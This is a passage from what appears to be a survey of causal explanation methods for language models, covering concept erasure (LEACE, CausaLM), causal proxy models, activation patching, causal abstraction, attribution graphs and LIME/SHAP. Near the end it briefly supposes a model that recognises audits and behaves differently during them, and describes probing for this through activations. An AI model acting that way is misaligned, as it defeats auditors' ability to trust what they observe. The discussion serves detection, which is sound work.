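One removal is rarely enough, because several directions may each partly reveal the concept. Abraham and colleagues made ten, although their classifiers' accuracy had fallen to chance after four or five. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 removals by INLP with a single removal along the difference between the two groups' averages. The single removal hid gender from linear classifiers about equally well and disturbed the similarities between other words less, though INLP did better on one test of biased word associations. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each removal also shortens the representation, which would eventually shrink to zero, and uses a non-linear classifier to avoid this.

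*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated fitting with a formula. If the analyst knows the value Z of the concept for every text, the formula is

r′ = r − Σ_rZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

where Σ_rZ is the covariance between the representation and the concept, and Σ_ZZ⁺ is the inverse of the concept's variance. For a concept with values 0 and 1, their product is the difference between the two groups' averages. Suppose one of the numbers in the representation averages 4 in reviews that mention the service and 2 in the others, and half the reviews mention it. The formula subtracts 1 from that number in the first group and adds 1 in the second, so both groups average 3.

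Usually the analyst has labels for some texts and wants to explain predictions for others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the version for that case:

r′ = r − Σ^½ P Σ^(+½) (r − μ)

From right to left, the formula subtracts the average representation μ, rescales the result so that it varies equally in all directions, keeps only the part along which the groups differ (P), and undoes the rescaling. It then subtracts that part from r. For a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction and changes the representations as little as possible while making the groups' averages equal.

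Equal averages stop linear classifiers from detecting a concept, but non-linear ones may still detect it. For example, a number might always be 0 when a review doesn't mention the service, and otherwise be −1 or +1 equally often. Both groups average 0, so LEACE doesn't change the number, but squaring it separates the groups. A head with a non-linear step, like those in Abraham and colleagues' experiments, can do something similar. The prediction may then still depend on the concept after the erasure, which would make the estimated effect too small.

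Erasing one concept can also damage others. In an earlier example, a model added 0.6 to a restaurant's score for good food and ignored service. Suppose its representation contains a number that is 1 when the food is good and 0 when it is bad. Because good food and good service tend to go together, this number averages 0.8 in reviews with good service and 0.2 in reviews with bad service. To erase information about service, LEACE has to make these averages equal too. When the service labels are known, it subtracts 0.3 from the food number in every review with good service, which lowers the score by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. An analyst would attribute this drop to service, but it came from removing part of the praise for the food.

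A variant called SPLINCE reduces this problem. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE as keeping LEACE's condition and adding the requirement that the representation's covariance with the task label stay the same. This protects information that predicts the star rating in general, but doesn't specifically protect information about food.

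Finally, erasure makes sense only for concepts that can be absent. Toker and colleagues applied LEACE only to their medical texts, because a patient can lack a symptom but an applicant always has an age.

### CausaLM

CausaLM tries to remove one concept while protecting others. The analyst uses a causal graph to choose the concept to remove and one or more control concepts to keep, such as service and food. The language model then goes through further training on several tasks at once. In simplified form, training minimises

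L = L_words + L_control − λ L_concept

The first term is the model's error in predicting words, and the second is its error in predicting the control concept. The third is the error of a classifier that predicts service from the representation. Because of the minus sign, training changes the representation to increase this error, while the classifier is trained to reduce it. Researchers call such a task adversarial. Abraham and colleagues set the task's weight, λ, to 0.1.

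The analyst then trains a new head, N′, on the new representation, φ′, and estimates the effect of removing service as

N′(φ′(x)) − N(φ(x))

As a by-product, this gives a model that should be unaffected by the concept, which Feder and colleagues suggest could help reduce bias.

The control concept addresses the damage to food, but preserving food conflicts with removing service. If food predicts service correctly 80 per cent of the time, a representation that keeps food will let a classifier guess service equally well. Training can at best remove whatever the representation reveals about service beyond what food reveals. Training also protects only the concepts the analyst lists, and Abraham and colleagues listed just one for each concept they removed, the one most correlated with it. Even if one classifier fails to recover service, another may succeed. Like erasure, CausaLM estimates only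 the effect of removing a concept.

### Causal Proxy Models

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a second network, the proxy P, to predict how the original network would respond to a change. P needs approximate counterfactuals during training but not afterwards.

In the simpler version, each possible change has its own marker, such as one for "service becomes positive". Take the lobster review x with the rude waiter, its edited version x̃ with the friendly waiter, and the marker t. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

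- L_copy = CE(f(x), P(x))
- L_change = CE(f(x̃), P(x; t))

CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly one set of probabilities matches another. The first error is small if the proxy gives the original review the same rating as the explained model. The second is small if the proxy, given the original review and the marker, predicts the explained model's rating for the edited review. Wu and colleagues gave the second error three times as much weight. For a new review, the estimated effect is P(x; t) − f(x), which can be calculated without writing an edited version of the review.

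In the other version, the analyst doesn't use a marker but overwrites a fixed block of numbers inside the proxy with those the proxy computes for a different review, one with good service. For BERT, the block has 192 numbers in the tenth of twelve layers. The block is the proxy's only source of information about the change, so training concentrates information about service there.

Unlike erasure and CausaLM, a proxy can estimate the effect of changing rude service to friendly service, but it depends heavily on its training pairs. Wu and colleagues trained proxies on either 19,684 pairs based on human edits or 74,574 pairs of reviews that matched on every concept except one, and the human edits gave better explanations. A proxy reproduces any error the edits share, such as excess enthusiasm, and can't estimate a change for which it had no training pairs.

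### Access and confounding

Abraham and colleagues compared what access each method needs and whether it controls for confounders. The table adds LEACE and the proxy, and lists what the analyst must fit for each explained model.

| Method | Access to the explained model | Fitted for each model | Control for confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Weights | One direction per concept | No |
| ConceptSHAP | Weights | Directions and small extra networks | No |
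| INLP | Weights | Several directions per concept and a new head | No |
| LEACE | Internal representations | Averages, covariances and one direction per two-valued concept | No |
| CausaLM | Training procedure | A retrained model for each concept | Yes, for listed concepts |
| Causal Proxy Model | Outputs, with weights as a starting point | A second network | Through the choice of training pairs |

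Explanations that use a model's internals can still be confounded. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP all need the model's weights, yet they can attribute the effect of food to service, as can a comparison of average scores. The S-Learner controls for labelled concepts by predicting the model's outputs from them, without using the weights.

### Why a direction doesn't fit another model

Training doesn't determine which number in a representation stands for which concept. Suppose one model stores service in its first number and food in its second, and another stores them the other way round. If each model's head uses the numbers accordingly, the two models give identical ratings. But the direction (1, 0) means better service in the first model and better food in the second. Real models usually spread a concept over many numbers, which makes the mismatch harder to spot.

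Models also differ in how many numbers they use and in the scale of those numbers. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the average variance of a number within a group of texts was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

Researchers can try to translate between models with a linear map. They run the same texts through both models and find the matrix T that best predicts one set of representations from the other:

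T = argmin ‖R_target − R_source T‖

Each row of R is the representation of one text. A direction v in the source model becomes vT in the target model. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested such maps on three chat models in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They steered each model towards happiness and had GPT-4o mini score, from 0 to 10, how well the output expressed it.

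| Model steered | No steering | Its own direction | Directions from the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16 and 8.92 |
| Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.32 and 7.66 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 9.34 and 7.72 |

Translated directions worked about as well as the model's own. They also worked when the map came from texts about a different concept, and a direction from a model with 0.5 billion parameters could steer one with 7 billion. However, Huang and colleagues chose the steering strength for happiness by hand, so the scores show that the directions work but are a poor guide to the relative size of their effects. For some concepts, such as sycophancy, even a model's own direction hardly changed the scores for its written answers.

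Sadeghi and Becker controlled the strength more strictly and got less favourable results. They fitted maps on 12,800 neutral texts, then tested truthfulness and sentiment in all six ordered pairs of models, for twelve combinations. Translated steering directions had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target model's own. Translated probes, which only detect a concept, kept 81 to 91 per cent of their performance above chance. Steering lost more than detection in eleven of the twelve combinations, though nine were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria. Some of the loss may be due to the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral ones.

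Other studies report partial success. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), translated directions scored on average 5.6 points lower on a measure of steering than the model's own directions. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using directions from the 1 and 3 billion parameter versions, and found that transfer works when the models' output vocabularies have a similar geometry. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) restricts the map to a rotation, tests it on concepts not used to fit it, and concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) transferred emotion concepts between models using maps fitted on 3,000 ordinary images, but mapping didn't improve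 the results for every pair of models.

These studies weaken the claim that a direction is useful only in the model it came from, but translating directions between models has little practical benefit for explanations. Translation saves the work of labelling texts for the target model, but fitting the map requires access to that model's representations. Steering also succeeds if the output clearly changes in the intended way, whereas an explanation has to get the sizes of effects right, or at least their order. If translation preserved 44 per cent of one concept's effect and 93 per cent of another's, true effects of 0.20 and 0.15 would appear as about 0.09 and 0.14, reversing their order.

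Sadeghi and Becker use one rule to translate a direction that detects a concept and a different rule for one that changes it. It isn't obvious which rule applies to TCAV, because TCAV finds its direction by training a detector and then uses it to represent a change.

### Updates and closed models

Updating a model changes its representations even if its architecture stays the same, so the analyst has to collect representations and fit the directions again. CausaLM requires a separate retrained model for each concept, so explaining four concepts in three versions of a model would take twelve. One proxy can cover many concepts, but the analyst needs a new one for each version of the explained model.

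Refitting also makes versions harder to compare. If the TCAV score for gender falls from 0.14 to 0.09 after an update, the model may have become less sensitive to gender, or the new direction may capture gender less well. An auditor who sends the same pairs of CVs to both versions avoids this ambiguity, because only the model has changed.

Outsiders can't fit these methods to even the first version of many commercial models. A customer can send text to GPT-4o and receive text back, but can't see its representations or compute its gradients. Toker and colleagues therefore ran LEACE and ConceptSHAP only on models with public weights. The developer could run these methods internally, but a regulator or rejected applicant would have to trust the developer's results.

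The version of the proxy with markers could be a partial exception, because both of its training errors use only the explained model's outputs. Wu and colleagues started each proxy from the explained model's weights, but starting from a public model instead would remove the need for access to those weights. The proxy would then be less similar to the explained model at first, and each explained model would still need a newly trained proxy.

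### Does a retrained model still explain the original?

CausaLM compares a network with a counterpart retrained to remove a concept, so the difference in their outputs may come partly from the retraining itself. Suppose the original network gives a review a score of 0.70 and the counterpart gives it 0.55. To measure how much of the drop comes from removing the concept, the analyst could train a second counterpart in the same way but without the adversarial task. If the second counterpart gave the review 0.62, retraining alone would account for 0.08 of the drop and removing the concept for the other 0.07.

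Abraham and colleagues suspect that a close connection to the original model helps explain why some methods did better than others in their tests. This is plausible, but the methods differed in many other ways.

The proxy has a similar problem. Its estimate, P(x; t) − f(x), subtracts one network's output from another's, so if the proxy scores every review 0.05 too high, every estimated effect will be 0.05 too high. Subtracting P(x) instead would cancel the error, but the result would then describe the proxy rather than f.

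The proxy's internal workings also differ from the original's. When Wu and colleagues overwrote the same block of numbers in the original BERT, without further training, the average error in the estimated effects was 0.80, compared with 0.45 for the trained proxy. The original evidently didn't keep each concept's information in that block. A proxy may therefore predict the original's outputs well without showing how the original computes them.

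Wu and colleagues respond by proposing to use the proxy instead of the original, so that the explanation describes the model that makes the decisions. To show that this loses little accuracy, they compared the models' ratings with human ratings using the F1 score, which here gives equal weight to each star rating and has a maximum of 1. The table shows the results for the proxies that use the block of numbers and were trained on human edits.

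| Explained model | F1 score of the original | F1 score of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The proxies' explanations were also more accurate for the proxies themselves than for the original models. The average error fell from 0.41 to 0.36 for GPT-2 and from 0.54 to 0.42 for the recurrent network.

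Judging by the accuracy figures, a company rating restaurant reviews could switch to a proxy without getting worse ratings, but the proxy might not make the same decisions. Two models that each rate 70 per cent of reviews correctly could disagree on up to 60 per cent of them, if they made their mistakes on different reviews. The proxies probably disagree with the originals far less often, because their training rewards agreement. But GPT-2's proxy scored higher than GPT-2, so it can't be an exact copy. A company would have to test a proxy as a new model, including for shortcuts and bias.

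Switching doesn't make the explanations exact either. The proxy's output for the rude-waiter review plus a marker can differ from its output for the friendly-waiter review, so GPT-2's proxy still had an error of 0.36 when it explained itself. The experiments also covered only small models on one task with five possible answers. A general chatbot has no fixed list of concepts for building the training pairs.

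Most importantly, only the model's owner can make the switch, and only for future decisions. An auditor examining a competitor's model can't replace it, and a customer the old model already turned down still needs an explanation of that model.

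## Can tracing a model's internal mechanisms supply causal explanations?

The methods in the previous section use a model's internal numbers to estimate how much a concept affects a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know which parts of the network produce the prediction and what each part computes. Their main technique is to change a part while the model runs and see how the output changes. Because they set a value instead of just observing it, their experiments measure causal effects. It is harder to tell how much of the model's behaviour those effects explain.

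### Copying an activation from one run into another

An activation is a number that some part of the network computes from a particular text. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two texts, copies one or more activations from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea from causal inference to language models. It treats a component of the network as a mediator, like the sore throat in the earlier medical example. A change in a text then affects the output indirectly through that component and directly through the rest of the network.

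The example uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts the next word. The table shows how likely GPT-2 was to continue two texts with "he" or "she".

| Text | "he" | "she" | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find out how much of this effect passes through one neuron, a researcher can:

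1. run the model on the text about the man and record the neuron's activation at the word "man";
2. run the model on the text about the nurse, but overwrite the neuron's activation at "nurse" with the recorded one;
3. compute the ratio again.

If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.70 (an invented figure), the indirect effect through this neuron would be 0.70 / 0.14 − 1 = 4. To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the text about the man while holding the neuron at its value from the text about the nurse.

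Vig and colleagues applied this to 2,873 sentences about 169 professions. The average total effect was about 112 in a small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a version with random parameters, so the bias comes from training. They also studied the model's 144 attention heads, the components that compute attention weights, using sentences in which "she" could refer to a nurse or a farmer. Changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144.

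These results show where the effect occurs but not what the ten heads compute. Changing "nurse" to "man" removes the profession as well as the stereotype, so a neuron's indirect effect could come from either. A patch isolates gender only if the two texts differ in nothing else. Tracing a model's internal mechanisms therefore still requires good counterfactual texts.

### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

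To learn what a component computes, a researcher can propose an algorithm and test whether the network follows it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for this. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task, matches its variables to places in the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching place. If it always does, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

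They illustrate the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds the first two and stores the sum at a certain location. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, and replaces the activations at that location with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. The result depends on what the location stores:

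| What the network stores there and uses | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| Only the second number | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. Other algorithms might also give 12 for these numbers, so the researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how closely an algorithm fits the network by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that answers every ordinary question correctly but fails this test.

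Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a version of BERT that predicted whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The sentences combined words like "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. BERT was right 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a recurrent network. The researchers suspected that BERT did well because it first computed how matching phrases in the two sentences were related and then combined the results.

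They tested this on 1,000 sentence pairs that the model had judged correctly, which gave a million possible swaps for each location. For each step of the algorithm, they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap had the predicted result. These groups contained a significant number of the examples for almost every step in BERT, but were much smaller in the recurrent network.

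BERT therefore follows the algorithm exactly on some sentences, but only approximately or not at all on others. Because the researchers found the groups by looking at the results, nobody can tell in advance whether the explanation will apply to a new sentence. The swaps were still much more informative than probes. Probes detected the relation between the objects of the two sentences at nearly every location the researchers considered, but swaps showed that only a few locations held it in a form that affected the answer.

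### Features and attribution graphs

Interchange interventions require an algorithm to test, and for most of what a chatbot does nobody has one. Researchers therefore also look for meaningful units in a network without deciding beforehand what the units should be. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give its training objective as minimising the average of

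‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ ‖φ(a)‖₁

Here φ turns the activations a into features, and ψ turns the features back into activations. The first term is small when the reconstructed activations are close to the originals. The second term adds up the sizes of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature and names it, for example "complaints about service".

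This objective doesn't guarantee that the model uses these features or that they are named correctly. Joshi and colleagues note that many different lists of features can score about equally well, and that automatic descriptions can score highly even for features found in random structure. They recommend training on texts in which concepts vary separately. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, even a method with mathematical guarantees won't separate them. The same problem arises with restaurant reviews in which good food and good service go together.

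Features describe the activations at one point in the network. To explain behaviour, researchers also have to show how components work together. A group of components that jointly produces a behaviour is called a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that finding circuits isn't the only approach. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described recurrent networks as machines that move between a limited number of states.

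An attribution graph, a technique Anthropic published in 2025, maps such a circuit for a single prompt. Researchers compute it on a replacement model, in which simpler components called transcoders imitate parts of the original network. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input. The arrows in the graph show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Anthropic reports that the graphs are informative for only some of the prompts its researchers have tried.

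Like the causal proxy models in the previous section, the replacement model may reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. Researchers can check an attribution graph by intervening on the original network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes such a check by the company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about the film *The Lion King*. An attribution graph pointed to 18 neurons connected with the film. When Goodfire removed them, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

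### What each experiment supports

The experiment leaves little doubt that the 18 neurons affect the answer, but it doesn't show that they are the mechanism behind it. Joshi and colleagues argue that much interpretability research makes the second kind of claim with evidence only for the first, and they use Pearl's three levels to separate the two. Their main example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests.

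| Finding | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| The activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Someone can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
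| For one successful jailbreak, a certain change would have made the model refuse | The change would have worked in this run | The change would work for other prompts |

Ablation (removing a component or setting it to a fixed value) and patching usually belong in the second row. Researchers typically report an average over a set of prompts. If removing a component reduces refusals from 90 to 60 out of 100 harmful requests, the removal changed the outcome for at least 30 of them, but the average doesn't identify which ones.

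Joshi and colleagues consider claims about individual cases largely unverifiable without further assumptions about what would have stayed the same. Vig and colleagues seem to hold the opposite view. They write that research on language models avoids the basic difficulty of drug trials because a researcher can run the same text under any intervention.

The disagreement mostly disappears once the claim is specific enough. To find out what the model would have answered to a prompt if a certain neuron had been at zero, someone can switch off any randomness in the choice of words, set the neuron to zero and run the prompt again. But if they ask what the model would have answered had it recognised the request as harmful, they need to know which activations amount to recognising harm, what values those would have had, and which other parts of the network would have changed too. They can't learn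 all this from a single run. Explanations for users or regulators will nearly always be of the second kind, because neurons mean nothing to them.

People can overinterpret steering results in a similar way. If adding a direction to the activations makes a model more honest, that doesn't prove the model represents honesty by that direction. The direction may mix honesty with other concepts, or it may push the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the direction also works on other kinds of text, leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and combines with other interventions as expected.

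They turn these points into a checklist. Researchers should state:

- the exact quantity they measured;
- which of Pearl's levels their method reaches;
- which level their claim needs, and whether the method reaches it;
- which other explanations they haven't ruled out;
- what they varied to test robustness;
- which models, tasks and texts the claim covers.

Goodfire's experiment measures how much the probability of "Scar" changes when the 18 neurons are removed, so its method reaches the level of intervention. Other groups of neurons could also explain the prediction, and the claim covers only one riddle in one model. These details would tell a reader more than the phrase "the Lion King neurons".

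Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of 53.5 per cent could suggest more than the method had established. The figure falls to 47 per cent if phrases like "the circuit" are treated as naming conventions. Papers on circuits had the highest rate.

These percentages are rough. Language models did most of the classification, and when seven of them repeated it under identical conditions, their rates ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The paper's classification instructions and checklist are also inconsistent in places. In the instructions, "the model encodes X" is a claim at the highest level, but in the checklist it needs only evidence of association. The two also put interchange interventions at different levels. Joshi and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean the findings in these papers are untrustworthy. It does mean that readers can't judge how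 strong the evidence is from words like "encodes".

### Several mechanisms for the same behaviour

Two accounts of a network's mechanism may fit every experiment that anyone has done, and careful wording can't settle which is right. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart.

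Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained tiny networks on logical tasks such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

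The networks were small enough for the researchers to list all the candidate explanations. In a network with two layers of three neurons, they found many circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, and both passed with perfect accuracy, each at more than one location.

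These networks are very different from a chatbot, so Yavuz looked for the same problem in language models with about one or two billion parameters. He used two-step questions, like the riddle whose answer is Scar. The first step leads to the film's main character, Simba, and the second to Simba's enemy. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. He then repeated this with all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

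| Model | Questions tested | Model came to prefer the first-step answer | Fewest neurons needed for "Simba" | Questions with two separate groups that each sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Patching 12 random neurons never had this result, so the selected ones clearly matter. But in 17 of the 28 successful cases, patching either of two groups with no neurons in common could change the model's preference, so neither group was the only mechanism. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at some of the results. He searched only within the 12 neurons he had selected, so there may be others outside them.

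The experiments also show that a successful patch can mislead. On average, activations copied from an unrelated question also removed most of the right answer's lead. Part of the effect therefore came from disturbing the model, so the patch doesn't prove that the neurons carry the information "Simba".

In a second set of experiments, on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons in a smaller Qwen model to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. This result alone does not show that the 12 neurons help the model to recall capitals. Giving them the values they had for *other* capitals changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The lead depended on the neurons being at roughly their usual level, and there was no sign that they held information specific to Paris. Zeroing them may have had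 an effect because zero is a value they never have.

The lack of a unique explanation matters more for some purposes than for others. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts a model's behaviour or helps people control it. If two groups of neurons can each produce a biased score, an applicant has no reason to care which one did, but a developer trying to remove the bias does, because disabling one group may leave the other in place. Yavuz cites earlier studies in which backup components took over when researchers disabled the main ones. Removing a component can then have little effect even though the model normally relies on it.

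### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction has another weakness. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers often use an alignment map to translate the network's activations into new coordinates before a swap, then translate them back afterwards. The standard method uses a linear map, which can do little more than rotate the activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, the test can't rule out any algorithm for a task that the network solves, because some alignment map will always make the algorithm fit. The proof assumes, most importantly, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output can be reached from every layer.

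The network that adds three numbers illustrates why. If every input leaves its own pattern of activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the pattern, calculate 4 + 5, and put the result in a slot labelled "sum of the first two". After the swap, the map can produce activations that make the rest of the network output 12. The test succeeds even if the network never added the first two numbers separately, because the map did that addition.

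This proof shows only that such a map exists, and it might be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on Pythia, a family of small language models. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer in this example is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names.

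With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted perfectly even in models with random parameters, which can't do the task. The fit held on examples that weren't used to train the map, so the maps had not simply memorised the answers. In the 410-million-parameter model, the fit was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

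The choice of map can also change where a computation seems to happen. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps. A researcher using only linear maps might have concluded that the network did its comparisons early.

One response is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly supports this. It reports that there was no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do so. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

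Researchers can guard against this by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits just as well there, a high score for the trained network is not evidence that it uses the algorithm. Linear maps do reasonably well on this test in the Pythia experiments, so the theorem is more a reason to distrust flexible maps than to give up causal abstraction.

### What a traced mechanism is good for

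Like the directions in the previous section, a mechanism found in one model doesn't carry over to another, so Yavuz had to select a new group of neurons for each model. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders also have to learn their features from one particular network's activations. Even within one model, Yavuz's groups kept their effect when he rephrased a question but had much less effect on other questions.

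Some researchers, including Nanda, reply that interpretability should be judged by its usefulness, even if it doesn't find the one true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to other settings. They mention that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features failed when the data changed. Tools that used the model's internals also had mixed results in the earlier auditing experiments.

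Tracing is an indirect way to explain a decision to a rejected applicant. The applicant wants to know whether the model would have accepted a man with the same qualifications, and someone can test that by changing the gender on the CV and running the model again. The neurons through which gender affects the score matter mainly to the developer, who can act on them.

But tracing, unlike changing the CV, might expose a model that recognises audits and behaves differently during them. A developer could look for activations that distinguish audits from ordinary applications, overwrite them with values from ordinary applications, and run the audit again. If a gap between men and women then appeared, the earlier result would no longer be reassuring. The developer would also have to overwrite other activations as a comparison, since overwriting activations can disrupt a model's answers without removing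 the intended information. If no gap appeared, the model might still be recognising the audit through neurons that nobody had found.

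## How can a model be explained from its inputs and outputs alone?

Anyone who can send text to a model can experiment on it. A rejected applicant's lawyer can change one line of the CV, resubmit it and compare the hiring model's scores, whereas finding the neurons that bias the model requires access to its weights. The hard part is deciding what to change and interpreting the difference in scores. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods of this kind, hide individual words. Other methods estimate the effect of a whole concept, using either existing texts or new ones written by a language model.

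### Hiding words

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time. They hide parts of the input, record how the output changes, and summarise the results in a simple formula that gives each part a weight. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe both methods as a search for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over altered versions x′ of the input. The bracket is the gap between the model's output and the formula's, π(x′) sets how much each version counts, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. LIME bases π on how close a version is to the original, and its penalty is the number of non-zero weights in the formula. SHAP chooses π and Ω so that the formula's weights are Shapley values, which ConceptSHAP also uses to divide credit among concepts.

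Take the two-word review "not good", with invented scores from a model that predicts how positive a review is:

| Words left in the review | Score |
|---|---|
| not good | 0.10 |
| good | 0.90 |
| not | 0.40 |
| none | 0.50 |

SHAP averages a word's effect with and without the other word. "Good" adds 0.4 on its own and subtracts 0.3 after "not", so its weight is 0.05. The weight of "not" is −0.45. For LIME, suppose the fit counts the full review as 1, each one-word version as 0.5 and the empty version as 0.1. If we ignore the penalty, the best-fitting formula gives "good" a weight of −0.16 and "not" a weight of −0.66.

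The two methods therefore give different answers about whether "good" raised the score, although both used the same four outputs. Deleting "good" from this review raises the score by 0.30, and neither weight matches that change.

### Are LIME and SHAP already causal?

LIME and SHAP are already causal in a limited sense, so one could object that they don't need replacing with causal methods. Both change the input and measure how the output changes, which is an intervention, and Gat and colleagues list both among the methods based on interventions. Each single deletion has a causal effect on the output, and no confounder can distort it.

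But this method deletes words, and people usually want to know the effect of a concept. Deleting "rude" from the lobster review leaves "Excellent lobster and decor, but waiter." The score for that text doesn't show what the model would predict if the review called the waiter friendly or didn't mention him. Some complaints, like the one about waiting forty minutes for the bill, can't be removed by deleting a single word.

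Texts with missing words are also unlike anything people write, so the model's output on them may be a poor guide to its output on real reviews. In data about criminal defendants, Slack and colleagues found that altered inputs looked clearly different from real ones. They used this difference to show that a classifier can base its decisions purely on race or gender and still get innocent-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP. Their experiments used tabular data, not text. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

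### An impossibility theorem

The weights have a more general limitation, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved for methods with two properties. A method is complete if the weights Φ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, a set of inputs chosen for comparison:

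Σ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever the model adds up one function per feature, the method gives each feature the weight it would have if its function were the entire model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along the path from the baseline to the input.

Suppose part of a hiring model's score depends only on years of experience, and the baseline is an applicant with no experience. The table gives that part of the score for two invented models.

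| Years of experience | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

For an applicant with five years of experience, the two properties require the weight to be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 in both models. One more year would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but nobody could tell from the weight which effect it would have.

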